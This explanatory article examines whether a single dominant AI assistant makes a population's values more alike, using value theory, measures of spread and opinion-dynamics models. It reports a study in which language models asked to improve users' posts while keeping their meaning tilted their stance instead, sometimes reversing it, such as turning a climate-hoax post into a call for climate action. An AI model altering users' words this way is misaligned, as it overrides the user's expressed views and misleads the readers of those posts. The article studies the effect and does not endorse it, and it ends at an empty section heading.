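# Whether a single dominant AI assistant makes a population's values more alike

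## What it means for a population's values to converge

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. People use assistants for help with homework and computer code, and also with questions on which values conflict, such as whether to accept a better job in a city where their partner does not want to live. If a large share of a population takes such questions to the same assistant, people's views may become more alike, move further apart or stay as different as they were. Becoming more alike is convergence, which many researchers call homogenization.

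An AI assistant can reach as many people as a newspaper while advising each of them privately, as a friend does. One friend's slant reaches few people, because a friend advises only a handful and different people have different friends. A newspaper gives many readers the same words, but it covers only the subjects its editors choose, it can't take up a reader's own dilemma, and its rivals can read it and reply. An assistant answers each user's own words on any subject, and it may still tell everyone much the same thing. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 150 US adults discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model's replies to different people were far more alike than those people's own messages were, although every conversation opened with the same scripted question, which will have made the replies more alike.

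### Opinions and values

An opinion is a position on one question, such as whether the state should raise the minimum wage. Psychologists usually speak of attitudes, which *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes as likes and dislikes toward anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism. A value is broader and more stable. Shalom Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. How a person ranks these goals is essential to the definition. Most people care to some degree about both success and kindness, but they differ in which they put first when the two conflict.

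Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbours on the circle share a motive, while values on opposite sides conflict. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement lies across from benevolence, but it goes well with seeking authority over others, so achievement lies next to power. The ten values form four higher-order groups in two opposed pairs:

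- Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation, that is, independence and novelty) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition).
- Self-enhancement (achievement and power) opposes self-transcendence (benevolence, which is concern for people close to oneself, and universalism, which extends the concern to all people and to nature).

The tenth value, hedonism, has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Hanel and colleagues report that researchers have found this structure in more than 80 countries. A later version of the theory divides the ten values into nineteen and keeps their circular arrangement.

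Values help to explain opinions but don't fully determine them. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 respondents completed a values scale and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. In Schwartz's analysis, people who gave high priority to conformity and tradition tended to agree less, and those who gave high priority to hedonism and universalism tended to agree more. But people can disagree about a policy without rejecting each other's values. Supporters of access to abortion often appeal to freedom and opponents to the sanctity of life, and neither side needs to deny the other's value. People who share a value may also understand it differently. When Hanel and colleagues asked participants in Brazil, India and the UK for situations in which values such as equality matter, some thought of treating one's children alike, others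 of equal pay or abolishing racism. It was rare for more than half of a country's participants to give the same kind of example. A population could therefore come to agree on a policy without its members changing how they rank their values, or come to put equality first while still disagreeing about what it requires.

### Priorities in the moment and priorities over years

The word "value" also covers two things that change at very different speeds. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, separate value traits, which are what matters to a person in general, from value states, which are what matters to that person in one situation. To measure value states, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them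 at the time. Someone who cares strongly about benevolence in general will not act on it at every hour of the day, because something in the situation has to prompt it.

Unlike these momentary priorities, a person's underlying ranking of values changes slowly. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for twelve years and correlated each person's ranking of nine values at the start with their ranking at the end. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.70 for the whole sample and 0.51 for Millennials, its youngest generation. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in two German panels, which ran for 18 and 26 years, that people's values keep changing until about the age of 40.

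An assistant might change a person's lasting hierarchy of values, or only the priorities that are active while they make a decision. Rahman and colleagues found a shift of the second kind, which had largely disappeared by the next task. A temporary shift can still matter because it occurs while the person is choosing. Schwartz (2022) remarks that people are seldom aware of their values until a decision brings two cherished values into conflict, which is also when they are likely to want advice. Someone who consults an assistant on every hard choice could act on shifted priorities each time without any lasting change in what they care about.

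### Average, spread and groups

Suppose each person's opinion of a policy is a number from 0 (complete opposition) to 10 (complete support). The average gives the centre of opinion. The spread is how far people differ from one another, and is usually measured by the standard deviation. To calculate it, you square each person's distance from the average, average the squares and take the square root.

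In a common shift everyone moves the same way by the same amount, so the average changes and the spread does not. In convergence the spread shrinks. Consensus is the limit of convergence, where everyone holds the same opinion. In polarization the population divides into groups whose average positions lie far apart. Five people who start at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 can undergo any of these while their average rises by exactly one point:

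| Outcome | Five positions | Average | Standard deviation | Distinct positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Common shift | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Convergence | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Polarization | 1, 3, 7, 9, 10 | 6 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Consensus | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

An experiment that reported only the average would give the same result, +1, for all four outcomes. In real populations, too, the average is a poor guide to the spread. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) placed 2.13 million people from 155 countries on five dimensions of political attitude and compared each country's average with its internal spread. The correlations lay between −0.23 and +0.24. Within countries, a person's position on social questions also barely predicted their position on economic ones (the median correlation was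 0.01, though it reached 0.54 in the United States). So a population might converge on one set of questions and remain just as divided on another.

The gap between two groups can close without the people inside either group becoming more alike. Suppose the people at 1 and 3 belong to one group and those at 5, 7 and 9 to another, so the group averages are 2 and 7. If the first group moves up three points, to 4 and 6, and the second moves down two, to 3, 5 and 7, both groups average 5, but people inside each group are exactly as far apart as before. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) across all five people falls from 8 to 2. The gap between the groups accounted for 6 of the original 8, and differences inside the groups account for the 2 that remain.

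In that case the overall spread fell along with the gap, but a gap can close while the overall spread stays the same. If the first group had ended at 1 and 9 and the second at 3, 5 and 7, both groups would again average 5, but the population would hold the same five positions it started with. A closing gap between countries, parties or generations is therefore weak evidence that individuals have grown more alike. Ibrahim and colleagues found that between 58 and 91 percent of the variation in political attitudes, depending on the dimension, lies within countries, which a comparison of national averages does not measure.

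Counting distinct positions can mislead badly, although it seems the most direct measure of diversity. The count can stay at five, for example, while the standard deviation halves. Counting clusters of opinion can mislead too. *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (2022) describes a population with many clusters in which 85 percent of people sit in one, which looks more like consensus than variety. Measures of grouping can also make a population look more varied than it is. Two camps that began at 2 and 8 and ended at 4.9 and 5.1 are still two camps, although they hardly disagree. For a family of models of mutual influence, *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) proves that measures based on variance always fall to zero, while measures based on groups settle at a value that depends on who is connected to whom.

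*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine senses of polarization and shows that for any two of them, one can rise while the other stays the same or falls. The terms are not standardized either. The paper uses "spread" for the distance between the two most extreme opinions and "dispersion" for what the standard deviation measures. In mathematical work on opinion, "convergence" often means only that opinions stop changing, even if they stop far apart (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, *Opinion Dynamics*, 2025).

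Measuring convergence in values takes an extra step because a person's values are a profile of several scores. In the usual questionnaire, respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble people described in short portraits. Researchers then subtract each respondent's own average, so someone who answers 5 throughout gets the same result as someone who answers 3 throughout, because neither ranks any value above another. The resulting profile has a direction, which depends on the relative weight of the values, and a magnitude, which is how sharply the person sets some values above others. If one person scores +2, +1, −1 and −2 on the four higher-order groups of values, and another scores +1, +0.5, −0.5 and −1, their profiles have the same direction, but the second person's preferences are half as pronounced. People can become more alike in magnitude while disagreeing as much as before about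 which values come first. At the last of their three measurements, Rahman and colleagues detected a narrowing of differences in magnitude but not in direction.

### The argument for convergence

The argument that a dominant assistant makes a population's values more alike has five premises.

1. Most people consult one assistant, or several that answer alike.
2. The assistant gives different people much the same value-laden answer.
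3. People move toward that answer.
4. The movements last, and they add up over many conversations.
5. No equally strong force pulls people apart.

The first premise can hold without a monopoly. Competition among three companies does little to prevent convergence if their products lean the same way, and in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved users' priorities in much the same direction. The premise does require wide use, because partial use can make values more spread out. Suppose people are spread evenly across positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the assistant's position is 9, and only the people at 5, 7 and 9 consult it. If each of them moves halfway toward the assistant's position, they end at 7, 8 and 9, while the people at 1 and 3 stay where they were. The standard deviation rises from 2.8 to 3.1.

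An answer can be value-laden, in the sense of the second premise, without recommending anything. In the dilemma about the job in another city, an assistant that leaves the decision to the user still has to raise some considerations first and discuss them at more length, such as the career before the relationship. The premise fails to the extent that the assistant adjusts its emphasis for each user or agrees with whatever the user already thinks.

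The third premise is a stronger claim than that assistants influence people. In the common shift above, something influenced all five people, but they ended no closer together. In the convergence, each went halfway toward a position of 7, so the person at 1 rose by three points, the person at 7 stayed, and the person at 9 came down by one. When people move toward an answer, those who start further from it have to move more, and those on opposite sides have to move in opposite directions. A rise in the average doesn't establish that either of these happened.

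The fourth premise extends the argument from single conversations to values in the full sense. A shift that fades within the hour doesn't change a person's hierarchy of values. For the premise to hold, either some of each conversation's effect must last, or people must return to the assistant so often that the shift is present whenever they make an important decision.

The fifth premise is about everything else in people's lives. Schwartz argues that people adapt their values to their circumstances, so that freedom of choice at work makes self-direction more important to them and conformity less, while economic hardship makes power and security more important. These circumstances differ from person to person even when everyone uses the same assistant. As Bramson and colleagues recount, Robert Abelson noticed in 1964 that models in which people imitate one another almost always end in universal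 agreement, and he wondered what assumptions would produce the lasting divisions found in studies of real communities. Since real populations do stay divided, something in them keeps imitation from producing agreement. Evidence is needed to tell whether it would also limit the influence of a shared adviser.

All five premises can hold to different degrees, and a weakness in one may reduce convergence without preventing it. The claim that convergence is bad is separate and needs its own defence, since a person could accept all five premises and welcome the result, at least on some questions. Bramson and colleagues mention racial integration, which large parts of the American public once fought vociferously and no longer do. Few people would want that disagreement back. They also cite a principle from the sociologists DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson that, other things being equal, the more dispersed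 opinion becomes, the harder it is for a political system to maintain a centrist consensus.

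## Models in which everyone consults one unchanging adviser

Mathematical models of opinion change show how far people would converge if everyone consulted an assistant whose position never moved. Each model has a rule for how people's opinions change as they hear one another, and the assistant is added as one more voice. The outcome depends heavily on the rule. Under one standard rule, even an assistant with very little influence eventually brings everyone to its position. Under another, people can disagree forever, and the assistant may move the average opinion without bringing members of the same community any closer together. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, caution that such models have very limited implications for real life and can serve at most as allegories. The models can still show which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

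### Repeated averaging

The psychologist John French proposed a simple rule in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it a general form in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that i gives to j. Each person's shares add up to 1. Suppose three colleagues hold positions 2, 5 and 8, and each gives half their attention to their own opinion and a quarter to each of the others. Their positions are 4.25, 5 and 5.75 after one round and about 4.8, 5 and 5.2 after two, and they keep moving toward 5. Mossel and Tamuz prove that opinions converge to a consensus in any finite population where people keep some weight on their own opinion and everyone listens to everyone else, directly or through others. The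 consensus is a weighted average of the initial opinions. If listening is mutual and people weight all their contacts equally, those with more contacts have more influence on it.

Now add an assistant with a fixed position a. Everyone gives it a share β of their attention, which is their reliance on it, and divides the rest as before:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1−β) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + βa

Subtracting a from both sides gives each person's distance from the assistant:

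xᵢ(t+1) − a = (1−β) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [xⱼ(t) − a]

An average of several distances can't exceed the largest of them, so after each round the largest distance from a is at most (1−β) times what it was before. After t rounds, it is at most (1−β)ᵗ times its initial value. At β = 0.05 this bound halves in about 14 rounds, because 0.95¹⁴ is 0.49. The bound shrinks towards zero, so everyone approaches a. An assistant fixed at 9 would take the three colleagues' average from 5 to about 7 after 14 rounds and to 8.8 after 60.

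Without the assistant, the colleagues would still have agreed, but on 5. So in a connected population, the assistant determines which position people agree on, but they would reach agreement without it. If groups never talk to each other, the assistant is the reason they all agree, since each group would otherwise agree on its own position.

A population can reach consensus on the assistant's position without everyone consulting it. Mossel and Tamuz set an exercise about a network with one "cheater", who never changes position. A condition for consensus that Shirzadi and colleagues review implies that everyone ends at the cheater's position if a chain of listening leads from each person to the cheater. In a connected network, one person consulting the assistant would therefore be enough, although the process could take extremely long and the spread of positions could widen along the way.

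A round is one occasion on which people revise their opinions, and the results don't specify how long it lasts, so 14 rounds might take two weeks or many years. The rule also assumes that people have no attachment to their initial views, which is why everyone eventually adopts the adviser's view even if they give it little weight. To account for the lasting disagreement in real communities, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, call for models that are richer but still simple enough to analyse.

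### Holding on to an original conviction

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, kept the averaging but let whatever first shaped a person's opinion, such as their circumstances, continue to act on it in every later round. In the notation now common, person i has an original conviction sᵢ and gives it a fixed weight λ, their stubbornness:

xᵢ(t+1) = λsᵢ + (1−λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

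(Shirzadi and colleagues use λ for the opposite quantity, a person's susceptibility to others.) With λ = 0 this is DeGroot's rule. With λ above 0, opinions still settle, but usually at different points for different people. Friedkin and Johnsen concluded that conformity and lasting conflict don't need separate theories, because one process of influence can produce either. They also warned that a strong effect of peers' average opinion doesn't show that people conform to a norm, since the settled opinions may still be scattered. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of the model with human subjects and real-world data, including work on book clubs and on the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

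The effect of a fixed adviser in this model takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a group is well mixed, meaning that each member hears the group's average opinion m, and that everyone has the same λ and β. The assistant takes a share β of the attention that members would otherwise give to the group. Once opinions have settled, each member's opinion satisfies

xᵢ = λsᵢ + (1−λ)[(1−β)m + βa]

Everything inside the square brackets is the same for all members, so it cancels when we subtract the opinion of another member, k:

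xᵢ − xₖ = λ(sᵢ − sₖ)

Differences inside the group settle at λ times the original ones, whatever the value of β. Take five people with convictions at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and a stubbornness of λ = 0.3. Without an assistant, they settle at 3.8, 4.4, 5.0, 5.6 and 6.2. With an assistant at position 9 and β = 0.2, they settle at about 5.1, 5.7, 6.3, 6.9 and 7.5. The standard deviation falls from 2.8 to 0.85 in both cases. All of the convergence comes from conversation, and the assistant shifts everyone by the same 1.3 points. It doesn't affect the differences because its position replaces part of the group average, and both are the same for everyone.

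The assistant does more between groups. Averaging the equation over a whole group, and writing S for the average of its members' original convictions, gives m = λS + (1−λ)[(1−β)m + βa]. Solving for m:

m = [λS + β(1−λ)a] / [λ + β(1−λ)]

If two groups never talk to each other but consult the same assistant, the terms in a cancel when we subtract one group's average from the other's:

m₁ − m₂ = (S₁ − S₂) × λ / [λ + β(1−λ)]

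Without an assistant the fraction is 1, and the gap does not change. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 the fraction is 0.3/0.44, so the gap falls to 0.68 of its original size. The gap never closes entirely while people keep some weight on their convictions. Even if they ignored each other and listened only to the assistant (β = 1), a fraction λ of the gap would remain.

Suppose the same five people form two isolated groups, one with convictions at 1 and 3 and the other at 5, 7 and 9. Conversation within the groups lowers the overall standard deviation only from 2.8 to 2.5, because most of the variation is between the groups. With the assistant, it falls to 1.7. In this model, then, a shared adviser mainly reduces the differences between groups that don't talk to each other.

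Most groups have some contact with one another, which already narrows the gap between them, so the assistant reduces it by less. If people give 80 percent of their social attention to their own group and 20 percent to the other, the gap settles at λ / [1 − 0.6(1−λ)(1−β)] of its original size, where 0.6 is the difference between the two shares. For λ = 0.3, this is 0.52 without an assistant and 0.45 with β = 0.2. The assistant therefore reduces the settled gap by about an eighth, compared with about a third when the groups are isolated.

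### Which influence the assistant displaces

So far, attention to the assistant has replaced attention to other people. But someone who consults it instead of thinking a question through puts less weight on their own conviction. Suppose people start with a weight of 0.3 on their conviction and 0.7 on their group, and then shift a tenth of the total weight to the assistant. Differences within a well-mixed group settle at a fraction of their original size equal to the weight left on conviction. For the gap between isolated groups, the fraction is the weight left on conviction divided by the sum of that weight and the assistant's weight.

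| Where the assistant's tenth comes from | Weight on own conviction | Weight on group | Differences inside a group, as a fraction of the original | Gap between isolated groups, as a fraction of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Attention to the group | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Both, in proportion | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Own conviction | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

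The assistant narrows the gap between isolated groups in every case, but it makes members of the same group more alike only if some of the weight they give it comes from the weight on their own convictions. When all of that weight, a tenth, comes from their convictions, differences within the group fall from 0.30 to 0.20 of their original size.

An assistant can leave a population more divided than before if it replaces contact between groups. In the earlier example, members of two groups give a fifth of their social attention to the other side, and the gap between the groups is 0.52 of its original size. If everyone gives that attention to the assistant instead, the gap grows to 0.68 of its original size. The other side pulls each group towards the opposite position, while the assistant pulls both groups towards the same point, which narrows the gap less. All these results depend on how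 much attention the assistant gets and what that attention is taken from, while the assistant's own position affects only the average.

Out, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, analyse a media source that reduces the weight people give to their own conviction and to their acquaintances by the same proportion, as in the third row of the table. They show that the source's influence depends heavily on whether its opinion stays fixed. In a network where everyone has the same number of connections, a fixed source that people weight as heavily as their own conviction moves the population's average halfway towards its own position, however large the population. If the source starts 20 percent above the average, the average rises by 10 percent. A source with the same slant that updates its opinion by the same rule as everyone else has almost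 no effect, because the population pulls it back. Among 10,000 people, it could raise the average by at most about 0.01 percent. An assistant retrained on what people write would fall somewhere between the two cases.

They also study two opposed sources of equal strength, each with half the population as its audience. In a network where everyone has equally many connections, the average opinion never changes, so a study that tracked only the average would detect no influence. Yet over many periods, people's opinions come to depend only on the sources and the network, not on their own starting convictions. If the sources carry enough weight, each audience ends up close to its own source. The argument about a dominant assistant therefore depends as much on its first premise, that there is one assistant or several that answer alike, as on the strength of the influence.

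The lasting disagreement in Friedkin and Johnsen's model depends on convictions that never change. Out and colleagues relax this assumption by dividing time into periods and letting the opinions people settle on in one period become their convictions in the next. With an adviser fixed at a, the reductions multiply. A gap that falls to 0.68 of its original size after one period falls to 0.46 after two and 0.15 after five, and the population approaches consensus on a, as it does under DeGroot's rule. Whether a fixed adviser produces partial or complete convergence therefore depends on the argument's fourth premise, that the movements last. Convergence is complete, even in a stubborn population, if each shift in opinion carries over into people's convictions.

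### Assistants that edit what people write to each other

An assistant can also influence people who never ask for its view. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users a tool that improved their draft posts, then withdrew it in 2026. If such a tool shifts each post slightly in the same direction, readers get a skewed picture of what others think. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured this shift and then modelled its effect on a population.

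Nine language models, eight of them open-weight, were given human-written texts on 13 contested topics. In one task a model turned an argument into a post, and in the other it improved an existing post. The models were instructed to keep the user's voice and meaning. Five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after editing. Together they classified the stance of human-written texts correctly in 87 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. The main analysis left out posts whose stance had reversed, since a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts their own view.

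Even among the remaining posts, the edits leaned consistently in one direction. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, moved posts towards support for feminism, abortion and action on climate change, and away from atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, with no clear tilt in a few combinations of model and topic. A model's tilt correlated moderately with the opinion it gave when asked to write a statement on the topic (r = 0.41). Atheism was an exception, because the models wrote positive statements about it but still tended to edit posts against it. An assistant's stated opinion is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will edit. When the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, its edits shifted accordingly, which suggests that the scores measure political direction.

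The tilt is clearest in the posts that switched sides. One post mocked an alarming claim about cracking ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The edited version warned about the ice and ended with a call for climate action. The table gives the percentage of posts that switched sides when Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, improved them.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
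|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 0.6 |
| Abortion | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Some of these switches may be classifier errors, but random errors would not produce such a lopsided pattern on feminism or climate change. The size of the tilt depends a good deal on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna switched far fewer posts than Gemma, and on atheism its switches leaned slightly in the opposite direction. The study had no human users, who might have rejected or corrected the edits.

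To work out the effect on a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the edit as a function. A person with opinion x publishes a post that expresses

f(x) = mx + (1−m)ν

where m lies between 0 and 1, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the one position that the edit leaves unchanged. If m = 0.8, every post moves a fifth of the way towards ν. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model people then average the edited posts of others, not their actual opinions:

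xᵢ(t+1) = λsᵢ + (1−λ)[m Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1−m)ν]

This is the equation for a population that consults a fixed adviser, where ν is the adviser's position and 1−m is everyone's reliance on it. The researchers therefore describe the editor as an "invisible neighbor" who influences every member of the network and whose position never changes. Earlier simulations gave the language model its own opinion. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023) used that approach and reported more favourable diversity of opinion when people relied only partly on the model.

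The tilt accumulates because people absorb edited posts, write new ones from their shifted opinions and have those edited too. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the total shift in the average equals the one-off shift, which is what a single edit of everyone's original opinion would produce, multiplied by

(1−λ) / [λ + (1−λ)(1−m)]

For λ = 0.1 and m = 0.8, the factor is about 3.2. If the average opinion starts at 0.40 and ν is 0.90, one round of editing moves the average expressed opinion by 0.10, to 0.50, but the average opinion people hold eventually settles at 0.72. With λ = 0.3 the factor drops to 1.6, and there is no amplification if people give half or more of the weight to their own convictions.

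The factor can be large even when the shift is small. If the edit moved posts a hundredth of the way towards ν (m = 0.99), the factor would rise to 8.3, but the average would move only from 0.40 to 0.44. The factor is the ratio of the final shift to the first one, and a mild edit leaves more room for growth after the first shift.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the process on part of the real Twitter network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits, and applied these only to users designated as adopters of the tool. In one set of runs, 40 percent of users initially leaned in favour of abortion. Without editing, the average opinion stayed opposed, and it moved towards support as more users adopted the tool. When 60 percent did, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off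 shift, depending on how stubborn users were and how opinion was divided at the start. It was largest where opinion was almost evenly balanced and the edits favoured the minority. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results. All these simulations used Gemma's edits, so an editor with a weaker tilt, as GPT-5.6 Luna appears to have, would probably shift the average less.

The reported outcomes concern only the average opinion, but the straight-line version of the model also has consequences for the spread. Its equation is the same as that of a fixed adviser, so editing leaves differences inside a well-mixed group at λ times their original size and narrows the gap between groups that never talk. For λ = 0.1 and m = 0.8, that gap falls to 0.36 of its original size. Public posts also become more alike than the opinions behind them, because two people whose opinions differ by one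 point publish posts that differ by only 0.8. Measuring the convergence of opinions from edited posts would therefore overestimate it.

That compression follows from the assumption that m is below 1. Real edits can also make a post more emphatic. Llama 3.1 8B raised the score of a mildly feminist post from 0.70 to 0.97, and a larger Gemma model lowered the atheism score of a post by someone nervous about becoming a vicar from 0.23 to 0.06. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate a tilt in one direction, so the examples don't show how often edits make posts more emphatic. But an editor that made both sides more emphatic would increase the differences people see in each other's posts, possibly without moving the average.

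Even if the simulations had recorded the spread, they would not have tested well whether gaps between groups narrow. They assign each user's initial leaning at random, regardless of whom the user follows, so the network contains few like-minded communities. A shared influence would reduce differences most between such communities. In the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some users' opinions also kept changing after the average had stabilized, except when users were sufficiently stubborn.

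## Models in which the assistant learns from the people it advises

The adviser in the models so far never changes its position. But developers retrain real assistants on new text, some of which people write with an assistant's help or after taking its advice. The assistant's position then depends on opinions it has already influenced. This retraining loop also underlies the lock-in hypothesis, the idea that assistants and their users entrench each other's existing beliefs. Three models published in 2026 describe versions of the loop. They differ most in how strongly the simulated people hold to their own convictions, which largely determines whether differences between people survive. The formulas below keep the symbols used so far, although the papers use some of the same letters for other quantities.

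### An assistant that averages what people think

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an assistant to DeGroot's rule of repeated averaging. People want to know a quantity that has a true value, and each starts with one private estimate of it. The estimates are unbiased and equally reliable, so the best available answer is the plain average of them all. People then revise their opinions just as they do with a fixed adviser, except that the assistant's position a now changes over time:

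a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1−ρ) Σⱼ τⱼ xⱼ(t)

The training weight τⱼ is the share of the training data that reflects person j's opinion, and these weights add up to 1. At each update, the assistant keeps a share ρ of its old position, where ρ is between 0 and 1, so a low ρ means fast updating. The assistant starts with no slant of its own. Its first position is the average of people's initial estimates, weighted by τ.

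As in DeGroot's model without an assistant, everyone in a connected population ends up with the same opinion, provided that nobody relies on the assistant alone. Because the averaging rule guarantees this agreement, the model can't be used to test whether diversity survives, but it can be used to study whose information decides the final opinion and how accurate that opinion is. Acemoglu and colleagues define the learning gap as the distance between the final opinion and the plain average of all the initial estimates.

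In this model, the population has a majority and a minority, and people are more likely to know members of their own group. Homophily, h, is the probability of a link within a group divided by the probability of a link between groups. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and h = 3. A majority member then has seven contacts for every five that a minority member has, because the majority member's own group is larger. Under the averaging rule, a group's influence is proportional to its size times its members' contacts, which is 2 × 7 = 14 for the majority and 1 × 5 = 5 for the minority. The majority's information therefore gets a weight of 14/19, or 0.737, in the final opinion, although the majority holds only two thirds of the information.

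In the next case, everyone consults an assistant with β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5. The learning gaps below apply when the two groups' average initial estimates are one unit apart.

| Case | Weight of the majority's information | Learning gap |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient answer | 0.667 | 0 |
| No assistant | 0.737 | 0.070 |
| Assistant with a training weight of 2/3 on the majority | 0.710 | 0.043 |
| Assistant with a training weight of 0.9 on the majority | 0.800 | 0.134 |

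An assistant whose training data reflect the sizes of the two groups corrects part of the network's bias. One that gets nine tenths of its data from the majority nearly doubles the bias. If the majority's training weight were 0.737, the assistant would change nothing, because it would only reproduce the influence the majority already has. To reach the efficient answer exactly, that weight would have to be about 0.56, below the majority's share of the population, to offset the advantage the network still gives the majority.

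The assistant also makes people agree sooner. Both groups hear the same a, so it cancels out of the difference between them. In the example, each round shrinks that difference to 46 percent of its previous size without the assistant and to 37 percent with it. In a much more segregated population, with h = 30, the figures are 92 and 74 percent, so with the assistant the difference halves in a little over two rounds instead of more than eight. A study that measured opinions before they settled would find a smaller spread with the assistant, even though the long-run spread is zero either way.

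### Updating speed and accuracy

When everyone relies on the assistant equally, the formula for the final opinion reduces to an average of two numbers, A and N:

final opinion = [βA + (1−ρ)N] / [β + (1−ρ)]

A is the assistant's first position, which is based on people's initial estimates. N combines the positions that the same training weights would yield after people had talked among themselves for one round, two rounds and so on, with later rounds counting for less. Conversation gives the majority extra influence, so N contains the network's bias. Faster updating (a lower ρ) puts more weight on N.

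| Share of its old position the assistant keeps (ρ) | Majority's weight in the final opinion, training weight 2/3 | Majority's weight in the final opinion, training weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.717 | 0.784 |
| 0.5 | 0.710 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.687 | 0.853 |
| Near 1 | 0.667 | 0.900 |

Slow updating makes the final opinion more accurate if the training data are balanced, but less accurate if they are lopsided, because the population then adopts the assistant's initial bias.

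Developers don't know exactly how segregated a population is or which groups rely on the assistant most. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that narrow the learning gap for every level of segregation h in a given range and every combination of reliance in the two groups. In their main theorem, they prove that an interval of training weights does this when updating is slow enough that ρ is above a threshold, but practically none does when ρ is below it.

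In the example, fast updating makes the effect of a given training weight depend on how much each group relies on the assistant. Without an assistant, the majority's weight is 0.737. At ρ = 0.5, a training weight of 0.7 improves on this by lowering the majority's weight to 0.723 if both groups have a reliance of 0.2. But if the minority's reliance is 0.4 and the majority's is 0.05, the majority's weight rises to 0.743. The minority loses influence because people who rely on the assistant pass on less of what they hear from each other. With very slow updating, the majority's weight is close to 0.70 in both cases.

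The standard is demanding because a training weight has to help even if one group relies on the assistant almost completely and the other hardly at all. Failing this test doesn't mean the assistant does harm. In the example with equal reliance and ρ = 0.5, any training weight between about 0.38 and 0.74 narrows the learning gap. The proof also assumes strong segregation. With a majority twice the size of the minority, the range of h must begin above 4 and extend beyond 40, so the example falls outside the theorem. Acemoglu and colleagues say these bounds simplify the proof and aren't necessary for the result.

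### Favouring the majority or the minority

When both groups rely on the assistant equally and the majority's training weight exceeds a certain level, the assistant always makes the final opinion less accurate, and the learning gap grows with segregation. For a majority twice as large as the minority, that level is 0.8, which is also the most influence the network alone could give the majority at any level of segregation.

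Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, when people rely lightly on the assistant, giving the minority extra training weight helps only at intermediate levels of segregation. The same pattern appears in the example when the majority's training weight is 0.4.

| Homophily | Majority's weight without an assistant | Majority's weight with the assistant | Effect on accuracy (efficient weight: 0.667) |
|---|---|---|---|
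| 1.1 | 0.674 | 0.594 | Worse |
| 3 | 0.737 | 0.606 | Slightly better |
| 30 | 0.792 | 0.484 | Worse |

At h = 1.1 the network has almost no bias to correct, so the tilt overcorrects. At h = 30 the two groups hardly talk to each other, and the assistant becomes the main channel between them. Its training weights then largely determine the final opinion, whether or not those weights are right. So a developer who wanted to correct for underrepresentation would need to know a lot about who talks to whom.

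### One general assistant or several specialized ones

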